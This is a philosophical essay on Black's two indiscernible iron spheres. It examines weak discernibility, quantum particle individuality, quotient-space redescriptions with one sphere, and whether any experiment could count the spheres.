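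$$\psi(x,y)\;:=\;\exists z_1\ldots\exists z_n\,\big[\varphi(x,z_1,\ldots,z_n)\wedge\neg\varphi(y,z_1,\ldots,z_n)\big].$$

The formula $\psi$ contains no names. It is true of $a$ and $b$, because the things we had named are examples of what it says exists. It is never true of a thing and itself, because that would be a contradiction. So the relation "$\psi$ holds between x and y in at least one order" weakly discerns $a$ and $b$. For example, if we start with "is two miles from Pollux", we get "there is something that x is two miles from and y is not", which is true of Castor and Pollux in either order.

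A could therefore have given up the names "Castor" and "Pollux", because everything A wanted to establish with them follows from the remark about distance. Ladyman and colleagues also prove that weak discernibility is the most discerning non-trivial relation of its kind. So if two things are not weakly discernible, we can't save the Identity of Indiscernibles by finding a weaker sort of difference between them.

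The theorem shows what we could express if each sphere already had a name, but not how to assign the names. The distance relation is symmetric, so we can't use it to attach "Castor" to one sphere rather than the other. Weak discernibility can support the claim that there are two spheres without determining which is which.

Muller thinks that this question has no meaning, because it asks for a description that fits only one sphere, and there isn't one. Coordinates don't provide one either. If we put Castor at $(0,0,0)$ and Pollux at $(0,2,0)$, only Castor is at the origin, but we chose where to put the origin, and moving everything two miles along the line of the spheres can put Pollux there instead. Muller therefore doesn't allow a predicate to discern things if it contains names or identity, or if it breaks a symmetry of the universe in question. The distance between the spheres is allowed,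 since it stays the same however we move or turn them together.

Muller goes further than he needs to in calling the question meaningless. If Adams is right that each sphere has a thisness, there is a fact about which one is Castor, although nobody can describe it in general terms. Weak discernibility neither requires nor excludes such facts.

Saunders accepts that we can't refer to one of two merely weakly discernible things by describing it. Pointing at one wouldn't help, since the observer would break the symmetry, as B's visitor does. In Adams's harder case, two globes have matching inhabitants who can each refer to their own globe. Saunders says that a general description of the universe already covers this fact, because it includes two inhabitants who each refer to the globe they are on. He thinks we can describe a part of such a universe only by describing the whole.

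### Whether the argument is circular

In 1903, Bertrand Russell wrote that "difference of relation presupposes two distinct terms", and concluded that such a difference can't be what makes the terms distinct. Steven French and Décio Krause made a similar objection to weak discernibility in 2006. According to this objection, we can't use the distance between Castor and Pollux to show that they are two unless we already know that it is a distance between two things.

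Muller replies by separating three questions:

1. How many things are there in the universe that someone has described?
2. How could anyone find out?
3. If there is more than one thing, do they also differ in some quality or relation?

Anyone who uses the spheres as a counterexample to the Identity of Indiscernibles already assumes that there are two, since one sphere wouldn't be a counterexample. A defender of the thesis can accept that assumption and show that the spheres can be told apart by a relation. This isn't circular, because the defender assumes only that there are two spheres and concludes, further, that they are weakly discernible.

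This is a good reply to B, who said that there were two spheres from the beginning, but not to Hacking's L, who disputes the answer to the first question. Muller accuses Hacking of confusing the first question with the third, but L openly asks the first. Muller also says that the distance *grounds* the distinctness of the spheres, meaning that they are two because of it. This could be true even though we assumed that they were two, just as we can infer a fire from smoke and then explain the smoke by the fire. But it needs a separate argument, which distinguishing the questions doesn't provide.

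Muller also considers a suggestion of Saunders's that would avoid assuming how many spheres there are. We call an iron sphere "Castor" and an iron sphere "Pollux", and leave it open whether they are the same. If there is some distance between them, they differ in a relation and so are two. If there is no distance between them, there is one sphere with two names. The Identity of Indiscernibles holds in both cases. Muller rejects this because the second case assumes the thesis. Without it, we couldn't rule out two spheres in exactly the same place.

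Caulton and Butterfield raise a more specific worry about circularity. "Is two miles from" discerns the spheres only if neither sphere is two miles from itself, but in a suitably closed space each would be. Whether space is closed seems to depend in turn on whether its *points* can be at a distance from themselves, so appealing to the shape of space would raise the same question again.

Hawley's version of the objection concerns the properties of being two miles from Castor and being two miles from Pollux. We would naturally explain why these are two properties and not one by saying that Castor and Pollux are distinct. But then, Hawley argues, we can't explain why Castor and Pollux are distinct by saying that they differ in these properties. Muller replies that the properties contain names, so nobody should have used them to discern the spheres. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because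 by the naming theorem we can discern the spheres with such properties exactly when we can discern them with a relation. If there were something wrong with using the properties, Muller would still need to explain why using the relation is any better.

### Differences that hold because things are distinct

Wörner (2021) gives a better answer to Hawley in *On making a difference*. He proposes that a difference between two things is trivial if it holds at least partly *because* they are distinct. For example, Socrates is a member of the set that contains only Socrates, and Plato isn't. The reason Plato isn't a member is that he isn't Socrates, so the difference is trivial.

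The spheres differ weakly because of four facts:

- Castor is two miles from Pollux.
- Pollux is two miles from Castor.
- Castor is not two miles from Castor.
- Pollux is not two miles from Pollux.

Wörner finds no good reason to think that any of these four facts is true even partly because Castor and Pollux are distinct. The same facts also explain why only Pollux has the property of being two miles from Castor. Hawley may be right that the two *properties* are distinct because the spheres are, but why the properties are distinct is a separate question from why a particular sphere has one of them.

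Erica Shumener argues that the weak difference depends on the general fact that nothing is two miles from itself, which in turn depends on the distinctness of the things that are two miles apart. Wörner replies that the four particular facts are enough without the general one. French and Krause appeal to Ruth Barcan Marcus's claim that individuals must exist before they can enter into relations. Wörner is willing to grant this, because even if a thing exists before it has any relations, its distinctness from other things need not explain why it has them.

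Wörner's defence is persuasive partly because it is modest. He claims only that the spheres don't refute the Identity of Indiscernibles if we let every non-trivial difference count. He doesn't claim to have shown that the principle is true, or try to explain why there are two spheres or why each exists. Adams could agree with all of this, because it may be both a basic fact that Castor isn't Pollux and a further fact that they are two miles apart.

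### The version that Black attacked

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry accepts that the spheres are weakly discernible, but points out that they are still a counterexample to the pure-property version of the thesis. Saunders likewise says that they are a counterexample to the principle as Leibniz stated it, and that only the broader principle he prefers is unaffected.

The entry adds that the broader principle needs a restriction. Any two things are distinct from each other and not from themselves, so "is distinct from" weakly discerns them, and allowing this relation makes the principle trivial. The entry argues that, without it, the principle amounts to the weakest version of the thesis, on which things may differ in properties that involve particular things, because things can't differ in their relations without also differing in the corresponding properties. This fits well with the naming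 theorem, by which two things differ weakly exactly when they differ in a way that we need names to express.

Bas van Fraassen and Isabelle Peschard object to the word "discernible". They argue that every point in space is one metre from some other point and not from itself, so this can't be a difference between points. B gave A the same answer in the dialogue. Muller replies that the difference was always meant to be a relation, not a property that one point has and another lacks. The relation holds between two points but not between a point and itself. Both sides agree about what is true of the points and disagree mainly about whether to call it a difference. B is probably right about ordinary usage, since we don't usually say that two things differ when everything we can say about one is equally true of the other. But Saunders uses "discernible" more broadly because relations like these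 are enough for counting.

Muller also normally takes the "cannot" in the thesis to be about what the laws of nature allow, whereas Black's example was about what is logically possible. Muller grants that any number of spheres could, logically, be in exactly the same place, and says only that the laws arguably forbid it. He could therefore be right about our universe without having shown that violations of the thesis are logically impossible.

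### Two vertices and no edge

Some pairs of things don't seem to have even a weak difference. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that can join them. If a graph has two vertices and an edge between them, each vertex is next to the other but not next to itself, as in Black's universe. Without the edge, nothing holds between the vertices except that they are distinct. According to Sheng (2022), in *Weakly Discerning Vertices in a Plenitude of Graphs*, Hannes Leitgeb and James Ladyman argued in 2008 that these two vertices are not discernible in any way.

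Naming the vertices $a$ and $b$ wouldn't help. The names let us describe a vertex as next to $a$ or next to $b$, but neither description is true of either vertex, so by the naming theorem the vertices aren't weakly discernible.

Rafael De Clercq replied in 2012 that the same vertices also belong to other graphs. One such graph has a third vertex, $c$, and a single edge joining $a$ and $c$, so $a$ has a neighbour and $b$ doesn't. Callum Duguid objected in 2016 that in another graph, the only edge joins $b$ and $c$. So $a$ and $b$ each have a neighbour in one such graph and lack one in another. To find a difference, we would have to specify one of these graphs, which we can do only by naming its vertices.

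Duguid accepted that, by the naming theorem, there must then be a relation without names that weakly discerns the vertices, but couldn't see what it might be. Sheng found one. Call the number of edges that meet at a vertex its degree, and consider the relation

$$\Phi(x,y):\ \text{there is a graph in which } x \text{ has a greater degree than } y.$$

This relation holds between $a$ and $b$ because of the graph in which $a$ is next to $c$, and between $b$ and $a$ because of the graph in which $b$ is next to $c$. It never holds between a vertex and itself, because no vertex has a greater degree than itself in the same graph.

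Sheng notes that the argument makes two assumptions. The first is that for any vertices and any choice of edges between them, there is a graph with just those vertices and edges. The second is that no vertex belongs only to a bare pattern. Leitgeb and Ladyman disagree with the second. They think that some graphs *are* bare patterns, whose vertices have no relations outside the pattern. If they are right, $a$ and $b$ don't appear in any other graph, so Sheng's relation doesn't apply to them.

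Even if we grant both assumptions, it isn't clear that Sheng's relation is more than trivial. De Clercq takes graphs to be sets, so there is an edge between $a$ and $c$ when the pair $\{a,c\}$ is on the graph's list of edges. There is no edge between $b$ and $c$ in the same graph because $\{a,c\}$ is the only pair on the list, and $\{b,c\}$ is a different pair because $b$ isn't $a$. By Wörner's test, then, the vertices differ in this way partly because they are distinct, just as Plato fails to belong to Socrates' set because Plato isn't Socrates. Someone who doesn't take graphs to be sets could resist this, but would have to say what else determines where the edges are.

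This defence would fail if Black's universe were like the edgeless graph, with no relation to tell the two spheres apart. But the spheres are some distance from each other. Broad's two bodiless minds have no distance between them, and if neither was aware of the other, there might be no relation to tell them apart. There might be none for Della Rocca's twenty spheres in one place either.

### Electrons

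Saunders was less interested in iron spheres than in quantum particles, because many physicists and philosophers thought that these were real counterexamples to the Identity of Indiscernibles. Two electrons can be in a joint state called the singlet:

$$\Psi=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(|{\uparrow}\rangle_1|{\downarrow}\rangle_2-|{\downarrow}\rangle_1|{\uparrow}\rangle_2\Big).$$

Spin is a property of particles. When we measure an electron's spin along a given direction, we always get either "up" or "down". If we measure both electrons of a singlet along the same direction, we always get one "up" and one "down", but the state doesn't determine which electron gives which result.

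In 1988, Steven French and Michael Redhead proved that particles like these share all their properties, if we take a particle's properties to be the probabilities of getting various results when we measure it. Morganti (2008), in *Weak Discernibility, Quantum Mechanics and the Generalist Picture*, goes through the proof. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 turns $\Psi$ into $-\Psi$, and the minus sign makes no difference to any probability. So for any quantity $O$ that we can measure on each particle, and any results $x$ and $y$,

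$$\mathrm{Prob}(O_1{=}x)=\mathrm{Prob}(O_2{=}x)$$

and

$$\mathrm{Prob}(O_1{=}x\mid O_2{=}y)=\mathrm{Prob}(O_2{=}x\mid O_1{=}y).$$

This is the swap argument again. The first equation means that these probabilities do not make the particles absolutely discernible, and the second that they do not make them relatively discernible. But neither equation rules out a relation that each particle has to the other and not to itself. Saunders gives the example of having opposite spin. Each electron has the opposite spin to the other, whatever direction we choose, and nothing has the opposite spin to itself.

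Electrons are fermions, the family of particles that includes the stable constituents of ordinary matter. The other main family, the bosons, includes photons, the particles of light. Saunders thought in 2003 that any two fermions of the same kind are weakly discernible, but that bosons can all be in the same state with no such relation between them. He concluded that bosons aren't really objects. On his view, saying that there are five photons in a certain state describes how strongly a field is excited, rather than counting five things. Hawley complains that it is ad hoc to treat the two families differently. Muller and Seevinck (2009), in *Discerning Elementary Particles*, extended the argument to bosons, and Caulton (2014), in *Discerning "indistinguishable" quantum systems*, amended their results and argued that particles of every kind are always weakly discernible.

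If this is right, a particle can be an individual in one universe and a relational in another. Muller imagines a universe with a single hydrogen atom. Its electron and proton differ in mass, so both are individuals. In a universe with a single helium atom, the two electrons would be relationals.

The main objection concerns the labels 1 and 2 in the formula for the singlet. They stand for two parts of a mathematical space. Dieks (2019), in *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects*, points out that a relation between these parts discerns two particles only if we have already assumed that each part represents a particle. The mathematics doesn't require this assumption. Dieks and Marijn Versteegh had argued in 2008 that we can make sense of the correlations between the measurements without supposing that there are any particles. Dieks also thinks it debatable whether the operators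 in these arguments represent physical relations.

Dieks accepts that Black's spheres are weakly discernible, but he thinks that quantum particles are more like money in a bank account, a comparison that da Costa and Holik (2013) quote with approval in *A formal framework for the study of the notion of undefined particle number in quantum mechanics*. If you have two dollars in your account, it makes no sense to ask which is which, because the account contains an amount of money rather than two separate dollars that are exactly alike. Da Costa and Holik allow that a weakly discerning relation can perhaps guarantee that there are two electrons, but they doubt that it does much more.

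Muller's best reply appeals to measurement. If two detectors far apart each register a particle, then just after the measurement there is something at one detector and something at the other, and the distance between them discerns them as it discerns Black's spheres. It would be odd to count two things then and one a moment earlier. But Muller also says that the particles' positions soon spread out again, so their locations no longer distinguish them. The detections are therefore good evidence for two *results*, and Dieks doesn't deny that there are two results.

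More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025) again ties weak discernibility to the assumption that the labels refer to different particles. *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts* (2026) describes the rules physicists use for identical particles as an amalgam of separate rules with separate justifications. On this view, an account of what the particles are could reasonably be based on their indistinguishability if the most important rules followed from it, but it is hard to find a single interpretation that fits them all.

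Dieks is probably right that the spheres are the easier case, since B can say where the iron is, and nobody can say anything similar about two electrons in a singlet state. But Hacking's L would make Dieks's complaint about the spheres too, because we can write down the names "Castor" and "Pollux" as easily as the labels 1 and 2.

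## Whether a one-sphere space reproduces the two-sphere facts

L can refuse to accept two names as evidence of two spheres, but L must still give K a description of the universe with one sphere in it. The usual description, in which space closes up on itself, works for some two-sphere universes but not for the one most people picture when they read Black.

### Folding a loop in half

Suppose first that space is a closed road, four miles round, with one sphere centred at mile 0 and another at mile 2. If everything slides two miles along the road, the sphere at mile 0 moves to mile 2, and the sphere at mile 2 moves to mile 4, which is mile 0 again. The spheres have swapped places, and every qualitative fact is unchanged.

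If we treat any two places that the slide exchanges as one place, mile 0 and mile 2 become one place, mile 0.5 and mile 2.5 become another, and so on. The result is a road two miles round with one sphere on it. Mathematicians call a space made this way a quotient. If you start at a sphere on the long road and go two miles in either direction, you reach a sphere exactly like it, while on the short road you return to the same sphere. The two journeys are alike at every step, however long you keep going.

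The map from the four-mile road to the two-mile road is a covering. Putman's *Yet another book on algebraic topology I* defines a covering as a map where every point in the smaller space has a neighbourhood above which the larger space consists of separate copies of that neighbourhood. Here, each short stretch of the two-mile road has two copies, on opposite sides of the four-mile road. The definition allows stretching, so to keep the spheres two miles apart we must also require the map to preserve the lengths of paths.

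Nothing depends on there being two spheres. Take a road $2N$ miles round with $N$ evenly spaced spheres, and send each place to its distance past the last sphere:

$$p_N:\ \mathbb{R}/2N\mathbb{Z}\to\mathbb{R}/2\mathbb{Z},\qquad t\mapsto t \bmod 2.$$

A loop road $2N$ miles long with a sphere every two miles covers the two-mile loop $N$ times. So a two-mile loop with one sphere, a four-mile loop with two and a forty-mile loop with twenty all match locally. An endless straight road with a sphere every two miles also matches them. Putman states that these are the only possibilities, because every connected covering of a circle is equivalent either to the line or to one of the loops.

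This explains why Ayer's endless series of sounds was such a good case for L. The series is a line, and L's circle of four sounds is the quotient of that line by a shift of four sounds, which moves every moment.

The match has limits even here. If the distance between two things is the length of the shortest route between them, everything is at zero distance from itself, because the shortest route is to stay put. In *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects*, Dieks says that a sphere can't be at a non-zero distance from itself if space has the usual Euclidean topology. On the shortest-route definition, this is true in every space. L must therefore take "two miles from" to mean "at the end of a straight journey of two miles from", as Adams puts it on Hacking's behalf.

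L also has to dispute more than the number of spheres. "The road is four miles round" doesn't mention spheres, but it is false on L's account. L can fairly reply that saying how long a closed road is requires saying when a traveller has come back to the *same* place, which is what K and L disagree about.

### Opposite ends of a spherical space

The same method works in three dimensions if space has the right shape. A spherical space is the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a globe. It has no edge, and anyone who goes straight ahead for long enough comes back to the start. We can describe it as the set of points at a fixed distance $R$ from the centre of a four-dimensional space:

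$$x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2=R^2.$$

Suppose the journey all the way round is four miles, which makes $R$ about 0.64 miles, and two iron spheres are at opposite points. Whichever way you leave one, you reach the other after two miles, just as every route due south from the North Pole leads to the South Pole. The swap reverses the sign of all four coordinates, which moves every place two miles to the opposite place.

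The quotient is called projective space, and Putman gives it as an example of a space with a two-to-one covering. It contains one sphere, and if you leave that sphere in any direction, you return to it after two miles. It has half the iron and half the space of the original universe, so the iron per cubic mile is the same. These features make it as good a redescription as L could want.

However, it redescribes one curved universe as another. Adams's version of Hacking's argument redescribes a Euclidean space as a tightly curved one, and we can detect that sort of curvature without counting globes. In our spherical space, a circle of radius $r$ miles has a circumference of $4\sin(\pi r/2)$ miles. Each sphere has a radius of half a mile, so a tape around its middle would measure about 2.83 miles, compared with about 3.14 in Euclidean space. L could propose a law under which tape measures shrink,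 but that would again rely on a strange law, which the closed space was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why Black's universe won't fold

L might try a flat space that is closed in one direction, so that a traveller who goes two miles that way returns to the start, while the other directions go on forever. This space is locally Euclidean and can hold a single sphere that lies two miles from itself. But unrolling it, as we unrolled the two-mile road into a line, gives an endless row of spheres rather than a pair.

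We can describe the difference without counting spheres. In Black's universe, you can leave a sphere in one direction and reach a sphere after two miles, but you reach nothing in the opposite direction. In the closed flat space, you reach a sphere either way. L promised to preserve every general truth that was not in dispute, and this fact about Black's universe is one of them.

No other closed space will do any better. Let the spheres' centres be $a$ and $b$, two miles apart in Euclidean space, and let $m$ be the point halfway between them. Let $f$ be any rearrangement of space that preserves distances and exchanges $a$ and $b$. Then

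$$|f(m)-b|=|f(m)-f(a)|=|m-a|=1,$$

$$|f(m)-a|=|f(m)-f(b)|=|m-b|=1.$$

So $f(m)$ is one mile from both centres. The midpoint $m$ is the only such point, so $f(m)=m$ for every swap $f$.

This rules out a covering. The quotient is ordinary at a place only if the swap moves some small neighbourhood of that place completely off itself. But every neighbourhood of $m$ still contains $m$ after the swap, so it overlaps itself. Every two-to-one covering of a connected space comes from a swap (Putman sets the proof as an exercise), so there is no other kind of covering to consider. So if Black's universe is Euclidean, no one-sphere space matches it everywhere.

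L can still fold the universe and accept an abnormal place. If swapping twice puts everything back, there are three ways to do the swap. The last row of the table gives the swap in spherical space for comparison.

| Swap | What it leaves in place | One-sphere quotient | Twin of a right-handed glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | A plane | Half of space, ending at a wall | Left-handed |
| Half-turn | A line | A space with a cone-like axis | Right-handed |
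| Point inversion | A point | A space with one abnormal point | Left-handed |
| Opposite points of a spherical space | Nothing | A closed space, ordinary everywhere | Right-handed |

*Crystallographic Topology 101* derives similar quotients for the symmetries of crystals, which also include mirrors, axes and inversion points. Mathematicians call these more general spaces orbifolds. In *Prolegomenon to an epistemology of orbifolds*, Bielińska and Read (2026) ask how anyone could find out whether they lived in one.

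### The wall, the axis and the point

Reflection in the plane halfway between the spheres gives a space that stops at a wall, with one sphere centred a mile away from it. The two-mile journey from sphere to sphere becomes a mile out to the wall and a mile back. Bielińska and Read point out that someone far from the wall couldn't distinguish this space from ordinary space. They say that there is no difference between left and right at the wall, and that whether a glove comes back from it as a glove for the other hand depends on the laws that govern gloves.

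This is very close to what A imagined about the man who walks towards the "mirror", since a wall that turns him back would have the same result as a closed space. It also helps answer A's question about what would happen to the man's body as he crossed the plane. In B's universe of reflected duplicates, a solid man could never cross it because he would always collide with his twin there, and in the quotient this collision corresponds to his walking into the wall.

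Hacking's L has already accepted walls along the two cut edges of the quarter chessboard. But L kept cutting the board until no symmetry was left, and a perfect sphere is much more symmetrical than a chessboard. If L treats the sphere's matching parts as one part, L removes the left half, then half of what remains, and so on, until only a single radius is left, half a mile of iron with no width. To stop at one whole sphere, L has to explain why the principle applies to the squares of a chessboard and not to the parts of a sphere. L might say that the squares are things in their own right and the parts of a sphere are not.

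The half-turn disrupts space less. Its axis passes through the midpoint at right angles to the line between the spheres. In the quotient, a circle of radius $r$ around the axis has a circumference of only $\pi r$, because the half-turn identifies the two halves of the original circle. Bielińska and Read describe a similar cone, made by treating three directions as one, and say that someone at its tip could detect it by drawing and measuring a small circle.

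The tip has the same topology as the rest of the cone, since one can stretch a paper cone flat into an ordinary disc, and a loop around the tip can slide over it and shrink to a point. They also say that the tip's topology is different, so that it would be abnormal even if we ignored distances, but this is true only if we include a record of how someone folded the cone. So L's axis is abnormal only in its distances and angles.

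Point inversion sends each place straight through the midpoint to the same distance on the other side. Only the midpoint stays where it was, but it is abnormal in a worse way. Opposite points on each small spherical surface around it become a single point, and no stretching can make the space there ordinary.

L can say that none of this matters because nothing ever happens at the midpoint. If places depend on things, as Leibniz thought, an abnormal place with nothing in it is hardly a real feature of the universe. But L also said that laws describe what *would* happen, and a traveller who set out from one sphere towards the other would reach the midpoint after a mile. On K's account the traveller would carry straight on, whereas on L's the straight path reverses there. L therefore has to give up the claim that no straight path ever turns back on itself, which is a general truth about Black's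 universe that doesn't mention the number of spheres.

### Napoleon's heart

B repairs the universe of duplicates by giving it a centre of symmetry that no material body can pass through. If we also remove the centre from space, point inversion moves every remaining point, and the universe has a proper covering map onto a universe with one Napoleon. So the change B made to keep two Napoleons gives A a better way to describe them as one.

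But the repair removes the midpoint of the straight line between the spheres' centres, so a traveller can no longer make the two-mile journey straight from one to the other. She can make the trip as close to two miles as she likes by passing just beside the missing point.

Black also makes a mistake about the result. He has B claim that, with a centre of symmetry, identical twins would be both right-handed or both left-handed. In three dimensions, point inversion is

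$$(x,y,z)\mapsto(-x,-y,-z).$$

Inversion through a point reverses all three coordinates. Reversing one turns a right hand into a left hand, reversing a second turns it back, and reversing the third turns it into a left hand again. So one Napoleon would still have his heart on the wrong side, which B was trying to avoid. B would have been right about a flat two-dimensional universe, where inversion through a point is a half-turn.

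A half-turn in three dimensions would keep both hearts on the left, but B would then have to make a whole line inaccessible instead of a single point, because any motion of Euclidean space that fixes a point and preserves handedness is a rotation about a line. A spherical space would solve both problems. The swap reverses four coordinates there, so it preserves handedness, and it moves every point. B could have had two Waterloos with every heart on the left and nothing inaccessible.

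B may not have needed a repair. Two Napoleons who are mirror images match in every distance and angle, and each would call the side his heart is on "left". Bielińska and Read report a common view that a hand alone in the universe has a handedness without being determinately left or right. On that view, the Napoleons have opposite handedness but nothing settles which is left-handed, so they could share every pure property. B could have said this to A, provided the laws of that universe didn't treat left and right differently.

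The space without a centre also fits L's claim that a lone glove is neither left nor right. If you carried a left-hand glove halfway round the missing point in the quotient, you would be back where you started with a right-hand glove, so you cannot consistently label every glove left or right.

### Two objects that match one

L might reply that what matters is which spheres are two miles from which, not the geometry. We can then leave out the space between them. The two-sphere model contains two objects, Castor and Pollux, each two miles from the other but not from itself. The one-sphere model contains one object, which is two miles from itself.

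Logicians call two models bisimilar if we can pair their objects so that paired objects have the same intrinsic properties, and every step from one has a matching step from the other that leads to another pair. We can pair both Castor and Pollux with the single sphere, since all three are iron spheres. A step from Castor leads to Pollux, and a step from Pollux leads to Castor. Each is matched by the single sphere's step back to itself, because that sphere is paired with both. Every step in the one-sphere model also has a match in the two-sphere model, so the models are bisimilar. Someone who reported only what each step led to would therefore report a sphere every time in both models.

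We can write reports of this kind in a formal language whose sentences describe what is true *here*. We build longer sentences with "not", "and" and "after some step, it is true that". Every sentence in this language has the same truth value at any two paired objects. This holds for sentences with no steps, and if it holds for a sentence, it also holds for the claim that some step leads to a place where that sentence is true.

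A sentence with variables can separate the models:

$$\exists x\,\neg Dxx,$$

or "something is not two miles from itself". This is true of the pair and false of the single sphere. It is a consequence of the relation that, in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, makes the spheres weakly discernible.

We can also prove that no sentence about steps is true everywhere, whatever marks the objects carry, in exactly those models where nothing is linked to itself. Suppose there were such a sentence. It would be true throughout the two-sphere model, however we marked the spheres. However we mark the single sphere, we can give Castor and Pollux the same marks. The models are then still bisimilar, so the sentence must also be true of the single sphere. But the single sphere is linked to itself, which contradicts our assumption.

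The language of steps cannot keep track of an object. To check that Castor is not two miles from itself, you have to remember which sphere you left and recognise whether you have come back to it. Adding a word for "the place where I started" lets the language distinguish the models. But L had already removed "No drop is ten diameters from itself" from the list of undisputed truths, and would treat the new sentence the same way. This doesn't settle the dispute between K and L, but it shows that they disagree about what is two miles from what, as well as about how many objects there are.

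### What the match leaves out

Two models can be bisimilar even when a quotient would have an abnormal place, because the models leave out the routes between objects. Suppose that Castor and Pollux are two towns. In the four-mile loop, two roads join them, and the slide exchanges the roads as well as the towns. In Black's universe, a single straight road joins them, and a swap turns it end to end around its midpoint. Folding that road in half gives a mile of road with a dead end. The bare two-sphere model is the same in both cases because it records only that the towns are two miles apart. L can therefore appeal to the bare models only by leaving out facts about the routes that K is entitled to include.

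Matching step by step can also merge things that are plainly different. Suppose that there are three spheres, and that a red road and a blue road leave each of them, both one-way and both two miles long:

- From the first sphere, the red road leads back to itself and the blue road leads to the second.
- From the second, the red road leads to the third and the blue road leads to the first.
- From the third, the red road leads to the second and the blue road leads back to itself.

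One road of each colour also arrives at every sphere. The three spheres therefore cover a single sphere with one red road and one blue road, both leading back to it. But no symmetry takes any of the three to another, because only the first has a red road back to itself and only the third has a blue one. Putman calls such coverings irregular.

Leibniz would count three spheres here, because they differ in pure properties. But a traveller who reported only the colour of each road and what it led to would have no more reason to count three than one. So if L merges the spheres in Black's universe because step-by-step observation can't separate them, L should also merge these three, which the Identity of Indiscernibles doesn't support. L would do better to rely on the swap and merge only what a symmetry exchanges.

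### Comparing symmetries

The swap gives K an argument that the two models are different. Some philosophers of physics compare theories by their models and the structure-preserving maps between them. They count two theories as equivalent if the models can be matched so that the maps between any two models of one theory correspond exactly to the maps between their partners in the other. Mathematicians call this an equivalence of categories. It requires matched models to have the same symmetries, because a symmetry is a structure-preserving map from a model to itself that another such map can undo.

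The two-sphere model has two symmetries, the swap and the one that leaves everything in place. The one-sphere model has only the second, so the two models can't be equivalent in this sense. The same is true of the roads. The four-mile loop has four symmetries, because we can turn it over as well as slide it, while the two-mile loop has two.

If L tries to build the second sphere out of the first by speaking of a "first copy" and a "second copy", the copies are labeled, and exchanging the copies doesn't preserve their labels. If L removes the labels to allow the exchange, L adds a symmetry that the one-sphere model lacks.

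Three spheres in a row, each linked only to its neighbours, have two symmetries, just as two spheres do, because we can swap the ends or leave everything alone. So this test doesn't simply count objects. Comparing symmetries can show that two models are not equivalent, but it can't prove that they are.

Hacking, as Adams reads him, can accept this result, because he denies only that the difference corresponds to anything in reality. But he can't defend that denial by saying the descriptions are two notations for the same structure. If both are correct, one has structure that reality lacks, and he needs another argument to show that the extra structure is not real.

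A familiar argument would be that physicists should remove any difference that a symmetry makes undetectable. Bielińska and Read distinguish two ways of doing this. Reduction replaces all the models related by a symmetry with a single new one, while sophistication keeps those models but treats them as having the same structure. Bielińska and Read classify folding space along a mirror as reduction, and doubt that it is needed to deal with left and right hands, partly because treating mirror-image situations as the same seems enough.

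That doubt also applies to the spheres. If we treat the swapped universe and the original as the same situation, that situation still contains two spheres. To get one sphere, we would also have to treat the two *places* that the swap exchanges as one place.

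## Whether any test could show how many spheres there are

K and L have been arguing about how to describe a universe from outside, but someone inside it might hope to count the spheres by experiment. In Black's dialogue, A thinks no experiment could do this for two exactly similar things. B replies that we can count things without being able to tell them apart. Two similar magnetic poles close together produce a different field of force from a single pole. If two exactly similar stars were too far away to inspect separately, we might still infer that there are two from their joint gravity or the way their light interferes. B suggests that physicists count the electrons in an atom in much the same way.

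### What an instrument can count

B is right about ordinary stars. When an astronomer catches a star's light in two separate mirrors and combines the beams, they produce bright and dark stripes. Two equally bright stars, a small angle $\theta$ apart, produce two sets of stripes. When the mirrors are $\lambda/2\theta$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, the bright stripes of one set fall on the dark stripes of the other and the pattern disappears. The astronomer can then count two stars without knowing anything that is true of only one of them.

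But this assumes that light from two directions comes from two stars. If space closed up on itself, light from a single star could reach the mirrors by two routes, and the stripes would disappear at the same distance.

With the magnetic poles, L doesn't even need a closed space. Let two like poles of strength $q$ be at $a$ and $b$. Their combined potential at a place $r$ is

$$\phi(r)=\frac{q}{|r-a|}+\frac{q}{|r-b|}.$$

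On the plane halfway between the poles, the poles' pushes perpendicular to the plane cancel, so no line of force crosses it. If a wall that no line of force can cross replaced everything beyond the plane, the field on the near side would not change. A superconducting sheet is such a wall, and physicists routinely calculate the field of a pole beside one by pretending that there is a second pole behind it. In our universe, B can rule out the sheet by going round to look, but nobody in B's universe of reflected duplicates can get past the plane.

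On a closed road, measuring the pull of the spheres can't even show how long the road is. On the four-mile road with two spheres, a meter half a mile past one of them registers a pull from half a mile behind, a mile and a half ahead, two and a half miles behind, and so on. A meter half a mile past the only sphere on a two-mile road registers the same pulls from the same distances, because the sphere's influence keeps going round.

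So B has shown that we can count two things without distinguishing them if we already know the laws and the shape of space. This answers A, who said that counting requires a difference, but not L, who disputes the laws and the shape.

### Painting a sphere red

A traveller can do more than a meter because she can make the spheres differ. Suppose she is alone on one of the closed roads, paints the sphere beside her red, and walks two miles. She comes back to a red sphere on the two-mile road but reaches a plain one on the four-mile road.

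| Who is on the road | Two miles round, one sphere | Four miles round, two spheres |
|---|---|---|
| A lone traveller, who paints one sphere | Red after two miles | Plain after two miles, red after four |
| A traveller at every sphere, all painting | Red after two miles | Red after two miles |
| Nobody | No observation | No observation |

She doesn't need the paint. If nothing blocked her view, she could look along the road and see her own back, either two or four miles away.

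B would object that a traveller who visits the spheres changes the universe. When A says that anyone who approached the two stars would have one on the left and one on the right, B agrees, but replies that the stars acquire these relations only when the observer arrives. A complains that nothing unobserved would then be observable. B has a point, since even standing beside one sphere gives it a neighbour that the other lacks. But a traveller who finds two spheres surely didn't add one by arriving. K will say that there were two all along, while L has to say that nothing determined the number until she came.

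The test fails if she has a twin. Suppose everything on the four-mile road happens twice, two miles apart. While she paints one sphere, her twin paints the other, and after walking two miles she finds a red sphere she never touched. Magnus (2004), in *Reckoning the Shape of Everything*, tells a longer version. An astronaut flies away from Earth in a straight line and reaches a planet that looks just like it. Her key opens what seems to be her front door. She could fly back and ask whether anyone had seen her arrive from the other side, but people there would say yes in either case, because a second Earth would have sent out an astronaut too.

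The people she lands among have to decide whether she is at home or trespassing. Magnus imagines them treating one Earth, two Earths, three Earths and so on up to infinitely many as equally likely. The chance that there is exactly one Earth is then zero, so they arrest her. Magnus admits that this reasoning would be irresponsible. It is also mathematically wrong, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

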